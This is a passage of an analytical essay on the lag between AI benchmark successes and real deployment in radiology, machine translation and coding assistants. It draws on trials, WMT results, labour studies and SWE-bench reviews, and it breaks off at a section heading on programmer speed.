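Most radiology models detect one finding in one kind of image. A hospital that uses a model to detect lung nodules on chest CTs needs another to detect rib fractures. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of American imaging. A radiologist would have to run dozens of models to cover a normal day's work, and would get separate answers rather than a description of each scan.

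False alarms also add up when a hospital uses many models. Suppose it runs 30 on every scan, and each correctly clears 95% of the patients who don't have the condition it detects. If the errors are independent, the chance that a healthy patient triggers no false alarms is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%. A radiologist would therefore still have to look at the scans of about four in five healthy patients.

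Buying the models is also tedious, since most manufacturers sell only one. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 502 of the 740 companies with an FDA-authorised AI device at the end of 2025 had exactly one.

This obstacle is getting smaller. One FDA-cleared product checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions (Blake, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, 2026). Other companies are developing software that drafts the whole report. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to such a product for chest X-rays, from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). In November it gave the same status to a product built on a foundation model, a large model trained for many tasks at once, as the maker announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough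 Device Designation* (2026). Breakthrough status speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit a company to sell the product. Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI, and in August the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should regulate such devices.

Models are often less accurate outside the hospital where they were trained, by up to 20 percentage points according to Mousa. A new hospital may have different scanners, patients and ways of recording data, and developers often don't find out in time. Of the 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Training datasets also tend to leave out blurred images and ambiguous diagnoses, so models are trained mostly on the cases that doctors find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks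 they leave on the image.

A model that outscores radiologists on a fixed set of images, even in a fair comparison, may not be better than them in the clinic. Mousa cites a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms (X-rays of the breast), in which their accuracy on a standard test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on real patients.

### Approval, liability and payment

Some of the delay comes from rules about who may read a scan and who pays. The FDA treats assistive software much more leniently than autonomous software. To sell an assistive tool, a company usually has to show only that the tool is as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. Mesko found that 1,553 of the 1,614 AI devices took this route, which generally requires no new clinical trial. To sell software that works without a doctor, a company must also show that the software will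 reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurry image or one from an unusual scanner. The FDA requires this extra evidence because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

Companies spend some of the time on this requirement because the software lacks an ability that radiologists have: it must learn to recognise a bad image. The rule that a company needs new approval after retraining its model is closer to pure friction, since it keeps products behind the research even when the new version is clearly better.

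Liability is a separate obstacle. Diagnostic errors cause about a third of malpractice payouts in American medicine, according to Mousa, and insurers worry that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. Many of their contracts now cover only interpretations that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Hospitals can't afford to let software sign reports on those terms. A manufacturer can solve this by accepting the liability itself, as Waymo does for its cars, but it then needs enough confidence in the product to risk the company's survival on it.

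Payment may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that used autonomous software for these patients would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee, however good the software was.

The possible savings are also smaller than radiologists' salaries suggest. Jack Brunner, who runs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, said in April 2026 that radiology labour was less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing every radiologist there would save less than $92 million a year, before paying for the software, while the county expected a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years.

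### Computer-aided mammography

American hospitals have adopted image-reading software quickly before, with poor results. In the 1990s, companies developed programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to check. In early trials, radiologists who used the software were more accurate than those who didn't. The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010, as Mousa recounts, radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

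Researchers then studied how the software performed in ordinary clinics, using 430,000 screening mammograms taken from 200,000 women at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that had adopted the software, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers than before. A later review of trials and studies found that the software led doctors to call back 10% more women for further tests, again without finding more cancer. The review also found that having a second person read each mammogram increased the number of cancers found and slightly reduced callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for the use of the software in 2018.

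Mammography is therefore evidence that hospitals can sometimes adopt AI quickly. The software reached three-quarters of the market within nine years of the first Medicare payments because it fitted into the existing routine, left a doctor responsible, and brought in a fee. Its failure also gives regulators and insurers a good reason to distrust results from controlled trials, so some of the later caution about radiology AI is a response to it.

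### How radiologists use AI advice

A doctor and AI software could in theory do better together than either does alone, but in practice people don't know when to believe the software. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, who co-wrote the CheXNet paper, gave Knowable Magazine the example of software that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%. Together they would miss only 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10) if their misses were independent and the radiologist always recognised which of them was right.

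In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts, and a different group then read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while the others found 68%. The gap was widest where the computer had missed the cancer, which suggests that the specialists took the lack of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of readers.

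*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own assessments, although both were based on largely the same evidence. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to both.

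If that is right, requiring a doctor to approve every output could sometimes make care worse as well as slower. It would also make the AI look less useful than it is, because a hospital measures only what the doctor and the software achieve together.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that modern AI helps in a real clinic comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

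The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. They tend to be aggressive, so a screening method that misses more of them is dangerous even if it saves time. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

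| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the first row as a 12% fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82. That difference could easily be chance. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a substantial fall or a modest rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI screening as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20%, which they narrowly did.

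The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it needs careful interpretation. Based on the percentages, screening caught about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, which matches the 29% increase the university reports. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 extra cancers would have caused symptoms before the next screening, the fall should have been much larger. Radiologists would probably have caught many of these cancers at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the patient. Finding a cancer one round earlier can still be valuable, but the trial doesn't show how many lives earlier detection saves.

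Radiologists did 44% less screen reading in the AI group, or about 1.12 readings per mammogram instead of two. At least one radiologist still looked at every image, so the AI was assisting them.

Such use is spreading quickly in Europe. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, and that a region has to do little more than connect the software to its existing IT systems. The Berlin company Vara (2026) says that more than half of Germany's organised breast screening runs on its software. In the United States, Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used any AI. European screening programmes are short of radiologists and have long paid for two readings, so using AI to replace one of them is an obvious saving.

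### How much faster the job could get

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, it took 36% of their time. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and deciding which scans a patient should have. If AI takes over a share *p* of the working time completely and everything else takes as long as before, the job speeds up by a factor of

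1 / (1 − *p*) = 1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

Even perfect, instant, free image reading would therefore let the same radiologists handle only 56% more patients. If AI doubled their reading speed, they could handle about 22% more, since 1 / (0.64 + 0.18) ≈ 1.22. Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies in "weak-link" models of growth, where unautomated tasks limit output.

The 36% figure is old and doesn't fit every radiologist. A reader who commented on Mousa's article pointed out that many now work entirely from home and hardly speak to patients. Jeff Chang, a founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a single night shift. For someone who spends 90% of the time reading, the same formula gives a tenfold gain, so the limit depends heavily on how hospitals divide the work. They could reorganise it so that a few radiologists do all the talking.

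Faster service also increases demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Mousa found no layoffs. Doctors ordered more scans, partly because they no longer had to wait three days for a report. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, an increase that would slightly more than offset the 1.56-fold gain from automating all image reading. Better scanners also contributed to this increase, but demand is still growing, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

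### Software that works without a radiologist

In 2018, the FDA authorised its first autonomous imaging AI, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it needs two photographs of a set resolution, centred on the same part of the retina. If glare or poor focus spoils them, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. The manufacturer compensates the clinic for harm from the software's errors if the clinic has followed the label.

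Rajpurkar and colleagues listed a 2016 paper on detecting diabetic retinopathy among several in which algorithms had outperformed medical professionals. Only two years later, the FDA allowed a company's system to do this task on its own. Regulators were evidently willing to approve autonomous AI when the task was narrow enough for the software to identify the cases it couldn't handle.

European regulators have allowed something similar for images that show nothing wrong. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists. On 2 September 2026 Vara announced the first such certification for breast screening. Its software may report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it, but at least one radiologist must read any that isn't clearly normal.

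In a blog post about the certification, Vara plays down algorithm quality as an obstacle and emphasises two others. A model's accuracy can drift when a clinic's equipment or patients change, and European law requires continuous human oversight of high-risk AI. The company built a system that monitors results at each site and returns the site to full human reading if the results move outside set limits. The system seems to be as much a technical advance as a legal one, because it addresses the loss of accuracy that radiology models have had at new hospitals.

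The company doesn't expect screening programmes to switch immediately, and each country's guidelines must permit it first, but the switch could then be fast. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so a programme would pass the ten-percent mark by letting software report just over a tenth of its normal cases. The software is already installed in much of Germany.

### Could hospitals replace radiologists now?

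Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks regulation is the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. At a public discussion in March 2026, he said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately if hospitals were willing to take on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He proposed having AI read breast scans first and radiologists check only the ones it flags as abnormal. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, added that for women who aren't at high risk, a negative result from his network's software is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

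That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because breast cancer is rare in any one round of screening. In the control group of MASAI, calling every woman healthy would have been wrong about 67 times in 10,000. Two radiologists missed about 18 cancers per 10,000 women, counted over two years of follow-up. Lubarsky's 3 may well be a good result, but that depends on how long the hospital waited for missed cancers to appear and how many women the software cleared.

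Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, said that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in Katz's hospitals, called on management to "value healers over algorithms". Brunner argued that the technology wasn't ready, and that lawyers, legislators and lobbyists would fight any change to the rules.

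Katz's specific proposal is close to what Vara is now allowed to do in Europe, so Suhail's blanket prediction looks too strong. But Katz's broader claim goes well beyond the evidence. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Mammography is also an unusually favourable case, with one standard type of image, one main question and a mostly healthy population. Replacing "a great deal of radiologists" would also require software that can read more complicated scans, such as an abdominal CT of a patient who has had three operations.

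### The four dates for medical imaging

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark date | 2017 | CheXNet outscores the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia |
| Launch date | 2018 | The FDA authorises IDx-DR for one eye disease |
| Field date | Not reached for the job as a whole | MASAI shows good results in 2026, but with a radiologist on every mammogram |
| Ten-percent date | Not reached | Doctors still sign nearly all reports |

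The deployment lag is nine years so far if we count from CheXNet, and shorter if we reject CheXNet as too weak a test. Most of that lag is due to missing ability, because no system can yet read the full range of scans as well as a radiologist. Friction is easiest to see in breast screening, where American payment rules and European guidelines now hold back software that may be ready for normal cases. But Vara's certification is only three months old, and the large German study behind it came out in 2025, so the rules have probably delayed that use by a year or two at most.

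## Machine translation

Machine translation of everyday text requires no licence or new equipment and costs almost nothing, so the frictions that slow adoption in hospitals should be weakest here. Free machine translation has been on the web since 1997, when the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish. Its translations were often very bad, but people who only wanted the gist of a foreign web page lost little by trying it. People therefore used machine translation for two decades before anyone could credibly claim that it matched professional translators.

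### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018, a Microsoft team claimed that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on news articles from the 2017 contest at WMT, a yearly conference where translation systems compete on fresh texts. The system collected candidate translations from nine neural networks and used several automatic scores to choose among them.

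Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English version, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Some raters are harsher than others, so the team converted each raw score *x* into

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's scores. By the team's definition, the machine had reached parity if a statistical test found no significant difference between its scores and those of the human translation.

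| English version | Average score | Average *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| Professional translation from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Professional correction of Google Translate's output | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Microsoft's public translator, October 2017 | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 | −0.468 |

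The less raters notice, the easier it is to reach parity under this definition. The team's raters were still sensitive enough to distinguish the professional translation from the corrected Google output, which scored only 1.2 points lower. Hassan and colleagues didn't claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text. But Microsoft's and Google's public translation services scored 13 to 15 points below the research system, so customers couldn't use the system that had reached parity.

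### What the raters could not see

Within months, two groups showed that the result depended on how the test was set up. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, seeing either single sentences or whole articles. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the machine version 50% of the time and the human version 41%, a difference that was not significant. With whole articles, they preferred the human version by 52% to 37%. They also preferred the human version for fluency in both settings, and more strongly with whole articles.

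Many translation errors can't be seen in a single sentence. Chinese often leaves out the subject, for example, so a translator has to work out from earlier sentences whether to write "he", "she" or "they". A system that translates each sentence separately has to guess, and a rater who sees only that sentence can't tell when the guess is wrong. The rater also can't tell when the system translates a company's name one way early in an article and another way later.

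*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way, 2018) found that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test set were translations of English news. Translated prose tends to be simpler and more literal than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back into English. On the sentences that Chinese journalists had written, the human translation was better. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did.

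Members of both groups later wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which called for professional raters, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language. WMT has since moved much closer to these practices, so its recent results are much better evidence than the 2018 claim.

### Quality since 2024

WMT groups translations into clusters when their scores are too close to separate statistically. Human translations were in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024, according to Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. A year later they were there for only 6 of 15, although the organisers had deliberately chosen harder texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report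 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as the human translators or better in 10 pairs. Most raters marked each error before giving a score from 0 to 100. These are some of the results for translation from English:

| Into | Human | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
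| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Gemini's narrow win over the human translator in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, is not evidence that it translates the language well. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable and say that AI systems often produced Swahili instead. The human translation scored so low that something must also have gone wrong with the translator or the raters, who agreed little with one another.

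People can produce better translations than the human ones used in these tests. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that between 19% and 87% of passages in WMT's human translations from 2022 to 2024 contained a marked error, depending on the language pair. Tom Kocmi, who helps run the contest, told the industry news site Slator that the translators face fatigue and time pressure and may not start from machine output. He considers claims of human parity unreliable. Kocmi and colleagues also note that sworn and published translations usually go through more checking than WMT's do. WMT therefore compares AI with an ordinary professional's work, which is a fair standard for most commercial jobs but too low for a contract or a novel.

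Human ratings from the 2026 contest put the leading systems roughly level with professionals. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, compiled a set of translations from several AI models, which raters scored alongside the contestants' translations. The human translators scored about 5 to 6.5 points higher than this set on shared texts. In the six language pairs that included human translators, the average lead of six top AI systems over the same set works out at about 5.3 points. The two comparisons use partly different texts, so a gap of about a point between these leads isn't meaningful.

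AI is still clearly weaker when the meaning depends on something outside the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents in 2026 but 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots. Some of that gap may come from harder language in the videos, since speech is difficult to translate even from a transcript.

Translation of less widely used languages has improved quickly, at least by automatic measures. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) tested current models on 64 such languages paired with English. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.8 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1, compared with 79.4 for Microsoft's ordinary translation service. But two other AI models gave these scores, and automatic scoring can be badly wrong. When Kanojia and colleagues compared seven families of models, they found almost no correlation between a widely used metric's ratings and people's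 ratings.

### Counting words or counting paid work

Machines do nearly all of the world's translation, measured in words. In April 2012, Franz Och, who then led Google Translate, wrote that it translated about as much in a day as all the world's professional translators did in a year. That would give Google alone 99.7% of the total (365/366). To reach a tenth of the total, it would have needed only a ninth of the professionals' output, or about 1/3,300 of its 2012 volume. Machine translation must therefore have passed ten percent years earlier, when it was still far worse than a professional.

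Most of this text, such as hotel reviews and messages from relatives, would never have gone to a human translator. Websites now also translate such text on a large scale. *The machine translation newsletter* (Machine Translate, 2026) reported in May that Reddit credited machine translation with record growth in international users.

Measuring adoption by spending would exclude this free use, but it would also understate how much paid work machines do. Suppose professionals charge $100,000 to translate a million words and a machine service charges $120. If half of all paying clients switched to the machine, it would do half of their translation but receive only about 0.1% of their spending. Total spending would also fall as machines took over more of the work.

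A better measure of displacement is what share of the work that would once have gone to professional translators is now done by machine alone. Companies certainly use unedited machine translation for support pages and internal documents, but nobody seems to track the total share. It may already exceed 10%.

### Post-editing

Much professional translation is now post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. This is assistive use, so it doesn't count towards the ten-percent date even if the translator changes only a few words. It can still reduce demand for translators considerably. Suppose a translator used to produce 2,500 words a day at ten cents a word, and now edits 5,000 words a day at five cents. Daily income stays at $250, but the same text takes half as many working days. Unless clients order twice as much, some translators lose work. If the drafts are poor and the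 translator manages only 4,000 words a day, daily income falls to $200.

In Microsoft's 2018 test, professional translation from scratch was slightly better than the corrected machine draft, but that order has probably reversed. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), Kim, Park and Kim ranked the 2026 entries using an automatic judge they had built. Human post-editing had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. If the judge is right, translating from scratch is now usually a mistake, but a person can still improve on the best systems' output.

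Human ratings were more mixed. Kanojia and colleagues report 0.81 errors per passage in the post-edited versions and 1.22 in the translations from scratch, but the post-edited versions had slightly more major errors (0.36 compared with 0.30). Editors may trust a fluent draft too much, as radiologists seem to have done with mammogram software that missed a cancer. However, the gap in major errors is small, and the two groups didn't necessarily work on the same passages.

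WMT itself now relies on machine drafts. WMT (2026) said that any reference translations for its 2026 quality-scoring task would be machine output, either post-edited by people or selected and reviewed by software.

### Effects on trade and jobs

In 2014 eBay introduced a better system for translating searches and listing titles for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu, compares the change in American sellers' exports to those countries with the change in exports to countries where eBay had not introduced the system. It estimates that the system raised exports on the platform by 10.9%. An earlier version estimated 17.5%, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the method.

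eBay's translation system was far worse than human translators, but it was good enough for shopping because a buyer who can read "leather boots, size 9" has most of the information she needs. eBay could also turn it on for a whole region at once without asking sellers or buyers to change anything. Few sellers would have hired a translator for a pair of boots, so most of this benefit came from translating listings that would otherwise have stayed untranslated.

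Translators did lose work elsewhere. The Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate came out as a phone app. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. The researchers estimated that growth was about 0.7 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of use, which adds up to roughly 28,000 jobs that employers would otherwise have created by 2023.

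Comparing regions directly could mislead, because places with many immigrants or tourists may differ in both their use of the app and their demand for translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that relies only on differences in app use that should be unrelated to local demand for translators. The result supported the same conclusion. But translators often work remotely for clients in other regions, so a local comparison can miss part of the effect or attribute it to the wrong place. This makes the national total of 28,000 less certain than the direction of the effect.

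If this estimate is even roughly right, the effect is large for such a small occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 80,000 interpreter and translator jobs in 2024 and expected growth of only about 2% over the following decade. These figures probably understate the harm to translators, because they include interpreters, whose work is harder to automate.

The column *How AI has de-skilled translation* in the Financial Times describes a similar pattern. Around 2010, the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped growing, and their pay began to fall relative to the average. More recently, their number has fallen too. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. These percentages may be too high, because people who have lost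 work are probably more willing to answer such a survey.

These losses began about eight years before Microsoft's parity claim. A cheap tool that is worse than a professional can still replace one on assignments that don't need professional quality. Translation is therefore evidence against the view that AI will have economic effects only after it matches people.

### Where people are still required

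The law still requires a person for many official translations. Spain's foreign ministry appoints sworn translators, whose signature and stamp make a translation official. American immigration rules are looser. A foreign-language document must come with an English translation, and the translator must certify that it is complete and accurate and that he or she is competent to translate. The translator can still start with a machine draft. The rule mainly ensures that someone answers for the result, so a model can't satisfy it, however accurate it becomes.

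Medical rules are more closely tied to translation quality. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services required health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of texts that are critical to a patient's rights or benefits, must be accurate, or contain complex or technical language. Earlier research supported this caution. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira and colleagues found that the software kept the meaning of 94% of the instructions they tested in Spanish, but only 55% in Armenian.

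Armenian also shows how such a rule can become outdated. In the 2026 WMT ratings, the AI translations that Kanojia and colleagues compiled averaged 81 out of 100 in Armenian, the highest of their 16 language pairs. Different raters score each language, so this doesn't prove that Armenian is now the easiest, and none of the texts were hospital instructions. But if current models are equally good at medical Armenian, part of the review requirement, once a sensible response to missing ability, is now friction.

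How good a translation must be before nobody needs to check it depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a review costs $30 a page and catches every serious error, and that such an error in a surgical consent form costs $100,000 on average. The review is worth paying for if the machine makes a serious error on more than

30 / 100,000 = 0.03%

of pages, or 3 in 10,000. If the text is a hotel review and an error costs $1, checking it is never worth $30. The same system can therefore be ready for one text and far from ready for another, with no change in its ability or in the law.

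Current systems probably don't meet the stricter standard. Tencent's team checked 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model and found that 21.2% left something out or added something. The new model cut that share by 74%, to about 5.5%. Many of these errors would be harmless, and larger models may do better, but 5.5% is far above 0.03%. Users often can't spot the errors. A doctor who doesn't read Armenian can't tell that the instructions omit a dose, and the patient has no English original to compare. Professionals make mistakes too, so important translations often get a second reader.

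Literary translation faces hardly any legal barriers. Kocmi and colleagues found that literary texts got the highest scores in the 2025 contest. For English, however, the literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. The raters also looked for errors, and a translation can be free of errors but lose the author's voice. Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025) argues that publishers may use AI anyway to reduce their dependence on expensive skilled labour, much as Henry Ford's assembly line replaced skilled mechanics. If so, readers' tastes will protect translators of literary fiction better than translators of cheap genre novels. American copyright law gives publishers another reason to hire a person, because it doesn't protect wording that a machine produced alone. This matters most for new translations of classics whose copyright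 has expired.

Interpreters translate speech, usually live, with no time to revise. Speech was the hardest category in the 2025 contest, even though the systems could work from a transcript. The best scores for translation into Estonian were 71.0 for speech and 96.8 for literature. A human interpreter can also ask a witness to repeat a word, or notice from a patient's face that he hasn't understood. Travellers already use phone apps to interpret in shops and taxis, where a misunderstanding does little harm. American federal courts must use a certified interpreter when one is reasonably available, so people would keep that job for some time even if software became better at it.

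No statute requires a person to translate an advertising campaign or an ordinary commercial contract, yet many companies still pay for post-editing. They probably don't trust the machine with texts where mistakes could be expensive, and the error rates suggest they are right. Law seems to be the main constraint on machine translation only in sworn and court work, which is a small part of all translation.

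### The four dates for translation

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | 1997 | AltaVista offers Babel Fish free on the web |
| Ten-percent date | 2012 at the latest, counted in words; unknown for paid work | Google Translate handles about as much in a day as professionals do in a year |
| Benchmark date | 2018 | Microsoft's system matches a professional on single sentences of Chinese news |
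| Field date | 2025, for ordinary texts in some major languages | AI beats professionals at WMT on whole documents, with mostly professional raters |

Measured by words translated, the deployment lag is negative, because deployment came at least six years before the performance milestone. For work that clients once gave to professionals, the lag is at most eight years so far, and it may already have ended without anyone measuring it. About seven of those eight years passed before AI could match an ordinary professional on whole documents, so the delay is mostly due to AI's lack of ability. The 2025 date for matching professionals is somewhat generous to AI, because WMT's translators worked under time pressure and no client was relying on the result.

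## Coding assistants

Small errors are more likely to ruin a program than a translation, because one misplaced character can stop a program from running. But a programmer finds out about that kind of mistake within seconds, while a doctor who can't read Armenian may never notice that a translation left out a dose. This difference probably explains much of why AI has spread so quickly in programming.

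GitHub Copilot, the first coding assistant that many programmers used, came out in 2021 and suggested the next few lines as they typed. With a coding agent, the programmer instead describes a change, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if something breaks.

### From contests to real software

AlphaCode, built by the AI company DeepMind, was the first system to do respectably in programming contests. It generated a huge number of candidate programs for each problem, ran them on the examples in the problem statement, threw away those that failed and submitted at most ten of the rest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that an average of 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode across ten contests on the website Codeforces. The figure ranged from 20.9% in AlphaCode's best contest to 73.9% in its worst.

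Three years later, AI had overtaken the best students. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11.

A programming contest problem fits on a page or two, with an exact specification and examples of correct output. Solving it takes perhaps a hundred lines of new code that nobody will have to maintain. Most professional work starts with an incomplete request and involves a codebase (all of a product's code) that may run to millions of lines. The programmer has to work out which lines matter, follow unwritten conventions, and avoid breaking features that other people depend on. There is no judge to confirm that the result is right, and a mistake may not show up for months.

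SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, is closer to the job. Each task is a real problem report from an open-source project. The model gets the code from before the fix and passes if its patch (a set of edits) satisfies hidden tests. In early 2025 the best models solved 40% to 52% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

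Scores on a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had tests that required details missing from the instructions, while others had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI's automated review found 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers found 249.

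A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if it passed every broken task, it also solved 338 of the sound ones, or 70%. The progress is real, but the score doesn't show whether the model solves 70% of sound tasks or nearly all of them. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

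### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review before they merge it into the main code. They care about more than whether the tests pass. METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. It also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so there is a lot of noise in such judgements. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score

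34 / 68 = 50%

On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some of these patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These milder faults accounted for much of the remaining trouble with Claude 4 Opus, one of the later models. The study also put the models at some disadvantage, because they got one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise. On the other hand, the fixes were small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

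An agent can be useful even if half its patches are bad. Suppose a fix takes time *w* to write by hand and an agent's draft takes time *r* to review, and let *p* be the chance that the draft is good enough. If the programmer throws away bad drafts and starts again, the average time per fix is

*r* + (1 − *p*)*w*

which is less than *w* whenever *r* < *pw*. With *p* at one half and a fix that takes an hour by hand, a 20-minute review brings the average down to 50 minutes. A 40-minute review raises it to 70 minutes, and the programmer would have been better off without the agent.

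### Does AI make programmers faster?

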